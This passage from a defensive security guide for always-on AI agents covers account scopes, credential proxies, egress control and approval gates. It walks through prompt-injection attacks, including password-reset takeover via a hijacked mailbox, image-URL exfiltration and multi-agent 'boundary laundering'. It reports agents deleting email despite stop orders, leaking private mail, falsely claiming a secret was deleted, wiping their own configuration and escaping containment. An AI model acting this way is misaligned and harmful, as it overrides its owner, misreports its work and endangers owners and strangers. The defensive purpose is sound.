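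| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters |
| `mail.google.com` | Do all of this except change settings, and delete mail permanently |

Many owners want an agent that drafts replies for them to check, but the permission scope for managing drafts also lets the agent send them. No scope limits the agent to one sender or label, so an agent that needs only this week's delivery notices can also read years of correspondence. The settings scope is riskier than it sounds, because a hijacked agent could use it to create a filter that hides the bank's warnings.

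Mail programs that use the older protocols IMAP, POP3 and SMTP need the broadest scope, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*. A skill that reads mail over IMAP therefore also gets permission to delete it permanently. Vaughn recommends app-specific passwords, which a service generates for a single program. They are easier to revoke than the main password, but a Gmail app password normally gives access to the mailbox through these protocols.

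The software that connects an agent to a service can also request more access than the task requires. In the forum post *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation program n8n asked for a way to limit it to sending mail. Google had also detected requests to read mail, modify it and have full access, which the user suspected n8n was adding.

Giving the agent its own mailbox avoids most of these problems. The owner writes a rule in his main mailbox that forwards the supplier's messages to the agent's address. If the supplier moves Thursday's delivery to Friday, the agent reads the message, edits the shared calendar, and replies from its own address or sends the owner a draft. It never sees the rest of his mail. The rule should list the senders to forward rather than the ones to block, because nobody can list every sensitive sender in advance.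 Gmail's delegation feature is not a substitute because a delegate can read the whole mailbox.

Forwarding reduces how many strangers can write to the agent, and how much the agent can disclose if a prompt injection succeeds. It doesn't stop prompt injection, because an attacker might compromise the supplier's own account or forge the supplier's address.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Email deserves more care than the other services because most websites reset forgotten passwords by email. An attacker who has hijacked an agent with access to the owner's mailbox can use this in four steps:

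1. He has the agent search for old receipts and welcome messages, which show where the owner has accounts.
2. On his own computer, he enters the owner's address on a shop's "forgotten password" page.
3. The shop emails a reset link, and the always-on agent reads it within minutes.
4. The agent sends the link to the attacker, who chooses a new password and logs in.

The agent needs only `gmail.readonly` to find the link, plus some way to send it out. If it also has `gmail.modify`, it can move the shop's message to the bin before the owner sees it. With `gmail.metadata` it could not read the link, but it could still read subject lines, where some services put a login code. A second factor sent by email does not help, but one from an authenticator app or a security key usually stops the attack if the service still asks for it after a reset.

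Read-only access to a main mailbox can amount to control of many accounts that the owner never connected to the agent. Vaughn tells readers not to connect their primary email at all. If an owner sets up only one separate account for the agent, it should be an email account.

The owner should register the agent's own accounts, like the account with the hosting company, to an email address that the agent cannot read. Otherwise a hijacked agent could, for example, reset its GitHub password and create a token with broader permissions. An alias of his main address works, as long as he doesn't forward its mail to the agent.

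### Links that rejoin separate accounts

Accounts that look separate may be connected through their recovery settings. To check, the owner can list every mailbox, phone number, account and device that the agent controls, then add every account that someone could log in to or recover using anything on the list. He repeats the second step until there is nothing left to add. The final list is the agent's blast radius across his accounts.

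The agent's account can safely use the owner's main mailbox for recovery, because the agent can't read that mailbox. But if the owner's main account uses the agent's mailbox for recovery, the agent may be able to take over the main account, and through it the owner's other accounts.

Shared sign-on creates a similar link. Many sites have a "Sign in with Google" button, so if the agent's browser is logged in to the owner's Google account, the agent can enter all the sites where the owner signs in that way, without a password. The agent's browser should be logged in only to the agent's own Google account, and the owner should not use that account to sign up for anything of his own.

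Phone numbers are easy to overlook. If the owner signs the agent's Mac in to his usual Apple account, his iPhone can forward ordinary text messages to it, and the agent can then read the login codes his bank sends as a second factor.

Reusing a password links accounts even if no setting connects them. If the agent's shop account has the same password as the owner's bank account, an attacker who steals the password to one can try it on the other.

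### Many tokens on one host

Separate accounts limit what each token grants, but they don't stop an attacker from stealing all the tokens together. OpenClaw keeps most of its credentials in its state folder, according to its *Secrets, storage, and logs*. Restricting the folder to its owner keeps out other users of the computer, but not a malicious skill, which normally runs as the same user as the agent.

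Criminals have already tried to steal these credentials. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, OpenClaw kept its keys in a single plaintext file that every skill could read, and that file was the main target of the malicious skills Koi found. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has an interest in the subject, but the fake weather skill Koi found did target such a file.

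OpenClaw now lets owners replace many of the plaintext keys with references to a password vault or another source. The gateway looks up the real values when it starts and keeps them in memory. This removes keys from files that the agent might read or that might be backed up. The maintainers warn that the references are "not a process-isolation boundary", and that any plaintext copy left in an old file is still readable. The feature doesn't cover OAuth refresh tokens or other credentials that change automatically. If the vault can be unlocked from the agent's user account, a hijacked agent may be able to run the same lookup.

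If an agent had its own accounts, a thief who copied its whole folder would get one shared calendar, one repository, some forwarded mail and a small amount of credit. If the folder held tokens for the owner's accounts instead, the thief would get the owner's entire mailbox and every account whose password can be reset through it.

### Credential injection

The owner can go further and keep the real tokens off the agent's machine, as Docker's and Anthropic's systems do. IMDA recommends credential injection, in which the agent uses a placeholder and a proxy (a program that relays network requests) replaces it with the real token. For the supplier's delivery, it works like this:

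1. The owner stores the real calendar token in a vault outside the agent's machine. He gives the agent a meaningless string in its place.
2. The agent prepares a request to move the delivery to Friday. The request contains the placeholder where the token would normally go, and the runtime sends it to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the request is going to the calendar service, because that is the only destination where it may use this token.
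4. It fetches the token from the vault, swaps it for the placeholder and sends the request on over an encrypted connection.
5. The calendar service makes the change and replies. The proxy passes the reply back to the agent, which has never held the token.

Without the check in the third step, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to the attacker's website, and the proxy would insert the real token. The proxy can also restrict which destinations the agent may contact.

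The proxy must run somewhere the agent can't control, such as another machine or the host outside the agent's virtual machine. It must also be able to read the requests, which are normally encrypted. The owner therefore either configures the runtime to send its requests to the proxy as if it were the service, or makes the agent's machine trust a certificate from the proxy.

Credential injection stops a hijacked agent from stealing the token, but not from misusing it. The agent can still send requests to delete every event in the calendar, and the proxy will add the token to each one.

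Some credentials don't fit this method. OpenClaw's WhatsApp login includes encryption keys that the runtime needs to read and write messages, so a placeholder can't replace them. Browser sessions are also awkward because the site keeps issuing new cookies to the browser. For these credentials, a separate account is the main protection.

### Expiry and rotation

An expiration date limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A 30-day token stolen at a random moment in its life has 15 days left on average, while a one-year token has about six months. GitHub allows fine-grained tokens that never expire, although its ready-made links for creating fine-grained tokens default to 30 days.

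OAuth access tokens are short-lived, but a thief who also takes the refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new ones. For long-running connections, GitHub recommends registering a GitHub App, a separate identity for software. The app uses a private key to obtain tokens that last an hour. If the owner keeps the key off the agent's machine and passes the agent only these tokens, each stolen token gives a thief at most an hour of access.

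IMDA recommends rotating credentials, which means replacing them, regularly even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, and also as soon as the agent behaves oddly, a vulnerability becomes public or a skill turns out to be malicious. Rotation helps against an attacker who copied a token once and left, but not against one who still has access to the machine and can copy the replacement. The order in which the owner revokes credentials and rebuilds the machine therefore matters after a breach.

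An attacker may also have created their own access. Microsoft's researchers list new OAuth approvals among the ways attackers keep control. A hijacked agent with the owner's browser session could authorise the attacker's program to read the mailbox, and that permission might remain even if the owner replaced every token they knew about. The owner should therefore replace the tokens and also check the list of connected programs in each account.

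If an always-on agent's token expires at two in the morning, the work stops until the owner notices. For a handful of tokens, a calendar reminder a few days before each expiry date is usually enough to prevent this, as long as the reminder doesn't depend on the agent.

### Spending caps

Expiry limits how long someone can misuse a login token, and a spending cap limits the resulting bill. The owner may need a cap even if nobody attacks him. One Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues reported that his agent got stuck in a retry loop overnight and used about two million language-model tokens (the units of text by which companies charge) in six hours. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, that would cost $20, or $560 if it continued for a week.

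Owners should set the spending cap with the company that bills them, because a hijacked agent may be able to edit any limit in its own configuration. The simplest cap is prepaid credit with automatic top-up switched off. Owners should check that the cap stops spending, since some cloud companies' "budgets" only send a warning. Giving the agent a separate key also keeps its usage apart from that of the owner's other programs, so they aren't cut off if the agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and reaches its cap.

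### Service rules and other costs

Services differ in whether they allow accounts run by software. Telegram and Discord provide bot accounts, but Discord forbids automating an ordinary user account. GitHub's terms have long allowed a person to keep one free "machine account" in addition to a personal one. WhatsApp restricts automated use of ordinary accounts and may ban numbers used to break its rules, and its official interface for software is meant for businesses. An owner should use the official route where there is one and read the current terms, because companies change them.

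Automated checks may flag even a permitted account if it is new, connects from a data centre and is active all night. Some services also require a phone number at sign-up and limit how many accounts can share it, which encourages people to reuse their own accounts. The risk of suspension is still a reason to keep the accounts separate, because a WhatsApp ban on the agent's number would leave the owner's number working, and he would not lose touch with everyone who uses it to reach him.

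Separate accounts also cost money, because many workplace services charge per user. An agent with full accounts for email, chat and code may need three extra licences. Some services can't share a single item with another account, so a scoped token is the narrowest access available.

At home, the main drawback of separate accounts is the effort. Each one needs its own password, second factor, recovery address and expiry dates, and an owner who tires of this may go back to connecting the agent to his own accounts. He can reduce the work by starting where a breach would do the most harm, with the mailbox first, then anything that can spend money, then the messaging number. Low-risk access, such as a read-only token for a calendar of football fixtures, can wait.

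## What can a hijacked agent still do from a separate machine?

Moving an agent to a separate machine does not disconnect it from its owner's accounts. Simon Willison pointed this out in January 2026, when people were buying Mac minis to keep OpenClaw from destroying their main computers but still connecting it to their private email.

Ross McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that sandboxes offer no protection if an attacker gets the agent to misuse the tools and credentials it needs for its job.

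### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker might control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data out

The attacker's instructions arrive in untrusted content, and the agent follows them by looking up private data and sending it to the attacker over an outside connection. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, this kind of theft fails. An agent that reads strangers' web pages can't leak private data if it holds none. An agent that works only on notes its owner wrote can send email without risking this attack, because no stranger can give it instructions.

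An agent that cannot send email may still have several ways to send data out. A hijacked agent can put stolen text into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. When a program loads the image, it sends a request to that address, and the attacker can read the text in the server's records. Willison notes that a link can do the same if the user clicks on it.

Access to an inbox gives an agent all three abilities. Anyone who knows the address can send it a message, and the agent can read years of private correspondence and send mail to anyone. Willison's example is a friendly message asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. In an article, the consultancy Thoughtworks calls email the canonical case and warns that read and write access to an inbox provides the whole trifecta.

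Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. But the owner of an always-on agent chooses which tools to combine, often from several developers. One tool may read private files and another may open web pages, and neither developer can see that the combination is dangerous.

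McKerchar acknowledges that most of the well-known examples are still demonstrations by researchers. He also cites an April 2026 study in which Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. Google found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data, and malicious attempts rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

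### Deletion, spending and impersonation

The trifecta describes data theft, but *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also considers attackers who redirect the agent to their own task or use it to cause damage, for example by deleting files. These attacks need only a way to instruct the agent and a tool that can change something. If an owner somehow closed every route for data to leave, he would prevent theft, but a hijacked agent could still delete all his email, because that doesn't require sending anything to the attacker.

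Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which McKerchar describes as a generalisation of the trifecta, covers more of these cases. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. Deleting an email or paying a bill counts as a change, even if no data leaks. Following the rule doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent with no access to anything sensitive could still publish a stranger's false claims.

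A hijacked agent can also spend money in ways its owner didn't foresee. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that bought its user a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. The user wanted this, but an attacker who hijacked such an agent could make it agree to a bad price. Another agent received a voice message it couldn't play, so it found a key for OpenAI's paid services and used it to transcribe the recording. This probably cost very little, but it shows that an agent may spend money through any key it can find, as well as through the payment methods its owner has set up.

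A hijacked agent with access to its owner's email can impersonate the owner, which can harm people who have never used an agent. For example, it could reply to a customer in an existing conversation and ask them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The customer would have little reason to doubt the request, and checking the sender's address wouldn't help because the address is genuine.

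The attacker may have no interest in the owner. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to the agent from threats through it, in which the agent becomes a means of attacking others. A Mac mini or rented server that runs day and night is useful for sending spam or guessing passwords on strangers' computers. Isolation keeps the attacker away from the owner's laptop, but it does not protect the strangers. The owner may also lose a rented server if the hosting company traces the attacks to it.

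### One malicious email in three arrangements

In a hypothetical example, an owner has ten years of tax returns in a folder on his laptop. His mailbox contains copies of the last four because he emailed them to his accountant. An attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary invoice, with hidden instructions for the agent to collect all the tax documents it can find and send them to an outside address.

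Suppose that the model obeys, that it needs no approval to act, and that nothing restricts where it can send data. Suppose also that the attacker cannot break out of the machine on which the agent runs. The table compares three arrangements:

| | A. Personal laptop, personal accounts | B. Separate machine, the same personal accounts | C. Separate machine, the agent's own accounts, selected forwarded mail |
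|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | All ten tax returns, the owner's other files, his whole mailbox and his calendars | The four returns in the mailbox, the rest of his mail and his calendars | A supplier's delivery notices, one shared calendar and the agent's own files |
| What it can change | The laptop's files, the owner's mail and his calendars | The owner's mail, his calendars and the agent's machine | The shared calendar, the agent's mailbox and the agent's machine |
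| What it can send | Ten returns and anything else it can read, from the owner's address | Four returns and anything else in his mail or calendars, from the owner's address | No tax returns, but the delivery notices and calendar entries, from the agent's address |

In arrangement B, the agent finds no tax folder on its own machine, so it searches the mailbox for messages to the accountant and sends the attachments to the attacker. The attacker gets the four most recent of the ten returns, which contain the owner's current address, income and tax number. The separate machine protects only the six older returns, which a criminal who wants to impersonate him hardly needs.

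With B, the attacker can also still reset the owner's passwords through the mailbox. If the laptop copies its documents to an online storage account that the owner has connected to the agent, the attacker can again reach all ten returns. B does protect everything that exists only on the laptop, such as family photographs, saved passwords and SSH keys. That may be a lot, so the separate machine is still worth having.

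In arrangement C, the malicious email probably doesn't reach the agent, because the owner forwards only the supplier's messages. The attacker would have to find the agent's own address or break into the supplier's account. If he succeeds and the agent obeys, it finds no tax returns in its mailbox. It could still cancel a delivery or tell the attacker when a valuable one is due.

C protects the tax returns only while the agent doesn't need them. If the owner wants help with his taxes and forwards the accountant's messages, the agent can leak the attachments just as it could in B. Thoughtworks describes sandboxing as a choice about what the owner is happy for an agent to access and to lose, and forwarding is the same kind of choice. The owner can reduce the loss by forwarding one return for a particular job and deleting it from the agent's mailbox afterwards.

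### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent in arrangement B can do serious damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her email. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent ran on a Mac mini. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

Yue asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 pm she had told it three times to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to bin everything from before 15 February except messages on a keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards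 that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

Yue blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the runtime replaces older material with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the agent lost her original instruction as a result. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. But this helps only if the model recognises what is important.

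Her explanation is plausible but not certain. Lost instructions would explain the first deletions better than they explain why the agent did not obey three new orders to stop. In a later post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the configuration files, but thought she might have missed something. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) classify the incident as "instruction amnesia" in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, but they rely on a press report and did not examine her agent.

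The story also grew as people repeated it. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ying and colleagues write that it deleted the entire inbox, and Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, said the same on the main stage of Mobile World Congress. Ahmed (2026) quotes her remarks in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* and reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views. The command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on the list, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration. Gmail normally keeps binned messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

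Yue had sensibly tried the agent on an unimportant "toy" inbox, where it worked for weeks. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial could not reveal the problem. She called trusting the result a "rookie mistake". Other owners could easily make the same mistake, because people naturally test an agent on a small amount of data that they wouldn't mind losing.

The Mac mini could not protect the email because the agent had permission to delete it, though the task required only permission to read it. If the agent had been given a read-only token, the mail service would have refused every deletion, regardless of what the agent had forgotten. If Yue had forwarded copies to a separate mailbox for the agent, it could have deleted only those copies, not the originals in her inbox.

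Afterwards the agent apologised and told her that it had saved a hard rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. A rule in the memory files lasts longer than one in a conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it, because the mail service does not enforce it. An attacker whose email persuaded the agent to ignore the rule could use the same permission to delete the same messages.

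### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes a more systematic attempt to find out what agents do with their access. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own cloud virtual machine, separate from the researchers' personal computers. The agents communicated through Discord and had their own ProtonMail accounts. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave them unrestricted command-line access and, in some cases, administrator rights.

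Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers played strangers, colleagues and impostors to try to make the agents misbehave. The report presents eleven case studies of what happened. The agents often did what a stranger openly asked, so most of the failures did not require hidden text.

Several agents disclosed private information. One, called Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner, in which the researchers had planted personal details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the owner's Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email containing it, Jarvis gave him the number along with bank and medical details.

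Ash had its own machine and mailbox, much as in arrangement C, but the mailbox still contained other people's messages. A separate account protects only the mail that the owner keeps out of it. People who write to the agent may not realise that a stranger can talk it into sharing their messages.

The agents also destroyed files and settings. A researcher told Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email set-up, which had taken a long time to install. It reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the email on ProtonMail's website. In another case, a researcher impersonated the owner in a new private chat, and Ash deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

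Attacks on Ash also affected other people. One researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules in an online document, then edited the document. Ash obeyed the new rules, removing people from a Discord server and trying to get other agents to shut down. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a fictional person was dangerous and asked it to tell others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list without trying to check it, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on.

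Some of the failures were less serious than they sound. Two agents that had been told to respond to each other's messages kept talking for at least nine days, but they used only about 60,000 language-model tokens, which would cost about 60 cents at the illustrative price of $10 per million used earlier. In another test, about ten emails with large attachments overloaded an agent's mail server, a failure that reflects the server's limits as much as the agent's behavior.

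The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused to spread a message with concealed instructions to other agents, and also refused more than 14 variations of a related trick that used fake signs of authority. Jarvis, which had leaked the bank details, would not alter stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. But the researchers warn that a failed attack doesn't prove an agent is safe. Several of them failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

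### What *Agents of Chaos* cannot show

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, and one example of each is enough to show that. They did not try to estimate how often failures occur, and did not record every unsuccessful attack. An ordinary owner is also unlikely to face twenty AI researchers who know his agent exists and have two weeks to attack it.

The study has no comparison group either. Every agent ran on a separate virtual machine, and no matching agents ran on personal laptops or with tighter permissions. The case studies describe damage to the agents' machines, accounts and contacts, but none to a researcher's own computer. This is only weak evidence that the isolation worked, because the researchers were mainly testing how the agents behaved, not whether they could escape.

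It is unclear how much the choice of model mattered, because different people attacked different agents with different methods. Ash and Jarvis, which had some of the worst failures, both used Kimi K2.5, but the two Claude agents also ran commands and handed over files at the request of someone who was not their owner.

The results also provide little evidence about agents working unattended, because OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study and people started most of the agents' actions. If the agents had acted on their own more often, the results might have been better or worse.

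To measure how much separate machines and accounts help, researchers would have to send the same malicious emails to agents running the same model in arrangements A, B and C, and count what each agent lost. An agent cannot disclose or delete messages its owner never gave it access to, so that part of the result is predictable without the experiment. It is much harder to predict how much damage an agent would do with the messages and tools it still needs.

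## How can its outgoing traffic and its actions be limited?

Even if a hijacked agent has its own machine and accounts, it can still send out any data it holds and misuse the tools it needs for its work. The owner can limit both with network rules that restrict which outside computers the machine can contact, and with checks outside the model that allow or block its requests. These limits work even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

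### From a firewall to an inspecting proxy

Egress control limits which outside destinations a host may contact. Ordinary firewalls mainly block incoming connections, so a hijacked agent can usually upload a file to an attacker's server. Thoughtworks calls egress control the most underrated control for agent safety and recommends a strict allowlist, which permits connections only to named destinations.

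A plain firewall can enforce an allowlist by checking the numerical address and port of each connection. But large services use many addresses, change them and sometimes share them with other companies' websites, so the list is hard to keep accurate. Encryption also hides the content, so a firewall can't distinguish a change to one calendar entry from the upload of a tax return to the same company.

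IMDA therefore recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy that applies the owner's rules. When the agent moves the supplier's delivery to Friday, it works like this:

1. The firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those to the proxy. Without this step, a program could ignore the proxy and connect directly.
2. The runtime asks the proxy for a connection to the calendar service.
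3. The proxy looks for the service's name on the allowlist and refuses the connection if it isn't there.
4. A simple proxy then passes the encrypted traffic along unread. An inspecting proxy decrypts the request, checks it against further rules and encrypts it again.
5. The proxy records the request and what it did with it.

An owner who uses credential injection already has a proxy that can read the agent's requests. The owner can add rules to this proxy that let the agent edit events but not delete a calendar, or that cap the number of requests per minute.

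McKerchar suggests scanning outgoing traffic with tools that programmers use to find passwords left in code, because many keys have a recognisable format. He also recommends flagging large uploads and connections to newly registered websites. These checks catch careless thefts but may miss a key that the agent encodes before sending. He warns that decrypting traffic is difficult and that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose.

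An owner who doesn't know which destinations the agent needs can log its connections for a week or two and build the allowlist from the log. The owner should check the list before adopting it, because if an attacker hijacked the agent during that time, the attacker's server will be on it.

### Where an allowlist leaks

An allowlist defeats the simplest attacks. It blocks the connection if a malicious skill tries to download a second program from its author's server, or if a hijacked agent tries to upload a tax return to an attacker's new website. It also stops the agent's machine from loading an image whose web address contains stolen text. It doesn't help if the agent puts the image in a chat message and the owner's phone loads it, because the phone isn't behind the agent's firewall.

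Thoughtworks points out that every permitted domain is also a possible way out for data. With email, for example, the agent's machine connects only to its mail company, which is on the list, but the mail company then delivers the tax return to the attacker. A permitted code host has the same weakness, because the attacker can open an account there and a hijacked agent can publish stolen text where the attacker can read it.

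For these services, the owner has to restrict the recipient as well as the company. McKerchar proposes "sealed" tools for this. A separate program holds the credential and makes the request in a fixed form. The agent can choose only the tool and a few values, such as a delivery number and a date, and can't change the web address or the rest of the request.

| Control | What it can check | What still gets through |
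|---|---|---|
| Plain firewall | The address and port | Anything sent to a permitted address |
| Proxy that checks names | The name of the service | Anything sent to a permitted service, including to an attacker's account there |
| Inspecting proxy | The content of each request | Data in a form that the rules don't cover |
| Sealed tool | The recipient, amount or date of one kind of action | Harmful values within the permitted range, such as the wrong date |

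An agent can't improvise with a sealed tool, and somebody has to write one for each job. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole setup, so he advises companies to start with their three to five most sensitive services. A household should start with the mail tool.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment service should enforce a spending threshold, and a code repository should block unsafe changes.

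### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

IMDA says an agent that can disable its own egress rules, logs or off switch "is not contained". It wants all three enforced by a separate system that the agent can't open or change.

OpenClaw's configuration doesn't meet that standard by itself. Its maintainers treat anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. An agent without a sandbox normally runs under the account that owns those files, so if it is hijacked, it may be able to rewrite any limit stored there.

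On a rented server, the owner can put the network rules in the hosting company's firewall. The rules for a virtual machine at home belong on the host, and those for a Mac mini belong on the router, protected by a password that the agent doesn't have. The proxy belongs outside the agent's machine too, as it does for credential injection. The agent's machine should send a copy of its logs to another computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent delete old ones.

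The agent shouldn't be able to extend its own powers. McKerchar suggests letting it propose new tools or permitted destinations, which take effect only after a person reviews and accepts them. Otherwise, an attacker can use one successful injection to install a tool that keeps them in control long after the malicious email is gone.

IMDA warns that settings deeper in the system can leave a network policy unenforced, and recommends trying things that should fail. From the agent's machine, an owner can try to open a website that isn't on the allowed list, or ask the agent to read a file it shouldn't be able to reach. The owner should repeat the test after major updates.

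### OpenAI's containment failures

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show the danger of relying on one network barrier. In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from a supposedly contained test environment, as OpenAI describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

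OpenAI's restrictions on its agents failed twice in about ten weeks, even though the company has security staff and a strong reason to contain them. Neither case much resembles an assistant that sorts invoices. The July agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and there were far more of them than any household would run. Between the two failures, OpenAI published the guide for companies, which says that no single layer of control can determine whether an action is safe. An owner should choose the agent's accounts and permissions on the assumption that the firewall might fail, so that an agent that gets past it has little to take.

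### Meta's Rule of Two

Another way to limit an agent is to restrict which abilities it can combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) sets out the rule behind McKerchar's generalisation of the lethal trifecta. Under this rule, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should combine no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally.

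Meta illustrates the three permitted pairs with an email assistant. In the example, an attacker sends a spam message instructing the assistant to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker.

| Properties the assistant keeps | How Meta restricts the third |
|---|---|
| Sensitive access and outside action | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Untrusted input and outside action | It runs without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment |
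| Untrusted input and sensitive access | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

If a job needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. An agent can also change pairs partway through. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

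Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, but soon updated the post with an objection. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe", but he pointed out that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. He conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

A security blog's annotated copy of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises two more problems. The first is how to tell spam from private email when both arrive in the same inbox. A list of trusted senders helps, but the second problem is that an attacker may have broken into a trusted sender's account.

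The blogger also asks whether "state" includes the agent's own notes. For an always-on agent, it has to. Suppose the agent reads a stranger's web page in the morning, without access to private data, and saves a note. In the afternoon, it loads the note in a session that can read private mail and send replies. Each session appears to follow the rule, but together they give the attacker all three properties. The owner therefore needs to apply the rule to everything that shares a memory and treat notes from the morning session as untrusted input.

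Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or replace narrow permissions. Most of what people want from an always-on agent runs in the background, where Meta also expects difficulty because asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Splitting one agent into several

An owner who needs all three properties can divide them among several agents, as IMDA's advice on narrow roles suggests. For example, an agent that has no access to the calendar can read the supplier's mail and pass only a delivery number and a new date to a second agent, which edits the calendar but never reads mail. An agent that browses the web can have its own machine, with wide internet access and no private data, so the others can keep strict allowlists.

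Narrow jobs also make hijacking harder. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test tasks by how much the user's request left open, then ran a standard set of attacks against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with no defence. The attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when outside content determined what the agent should do, as in a request to complete everything on an online to-do list, and 63.9 and 43.3 per cent of the time for the two more specific kinds of request. Newer models resist these attacks far better, so the gap is more informative than the rates. Asking an agent to deal with whatever comes into an inbox is a request of the most vulnerable kind.

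The split stops working if the agents can pass each other free text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. Each agent used CaMeL, a protection that stops outside text from changing the agent's plan. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

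The first agent passed the database's contents to the coordinator as data, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent trusted its instructions, so it sent the summary to Julie and the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prevented it by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and using fixed code to keep anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In the delivery example, the owner can get much the same result by letting the mail agent pass on only a number and a date.

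A shared memory can undo the split more slowly. IMDA gives an example of two notes that look harmless on their own. One says to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other says to export any such collection to an outside backup. If the mail agent saves these notes in a memory that the finance agent also loads, the finance agent may follow both the next time it writes a report. Each agent should therefore have its own memory.

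Unless each agent has its own gateway, an OpenClaw owner also has to limit each agent to its own sessions and turn off messages between agents. Sandboxing only one agent limits what that agent can look up, but agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's transcripts.

### Approval that the system enforces

A person should decide each time whether the agent may take certain actions. IMDA's examples are payments, deleting critical data, running code in live systems and sending messages to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. McKerchar adds any change to the agent's own tools, credentials or network rules.

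Summer Yue's agent deleted her email even though she had told it to ask first, so an instruction alone is not enough. A program outside the model can enforce approval by holding the request until the owner answers through a channel that the agent can't use. If the agent tries to email a tax return to an unknown address, for example, the mail tool keeps the draft, notifies the owner's phone, and sends the message only if the owner confirms there.

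The agent could bypass this confirmation if the owner gave it by clicking a button in a browser that the agent controls. McKerchar prefers passkeys, which let the owner authorise one particular request with a fingerprint or face. He thinks a chat bot that issues a new code for each request is a meaningful start, though the agent must not be able to read that chat.

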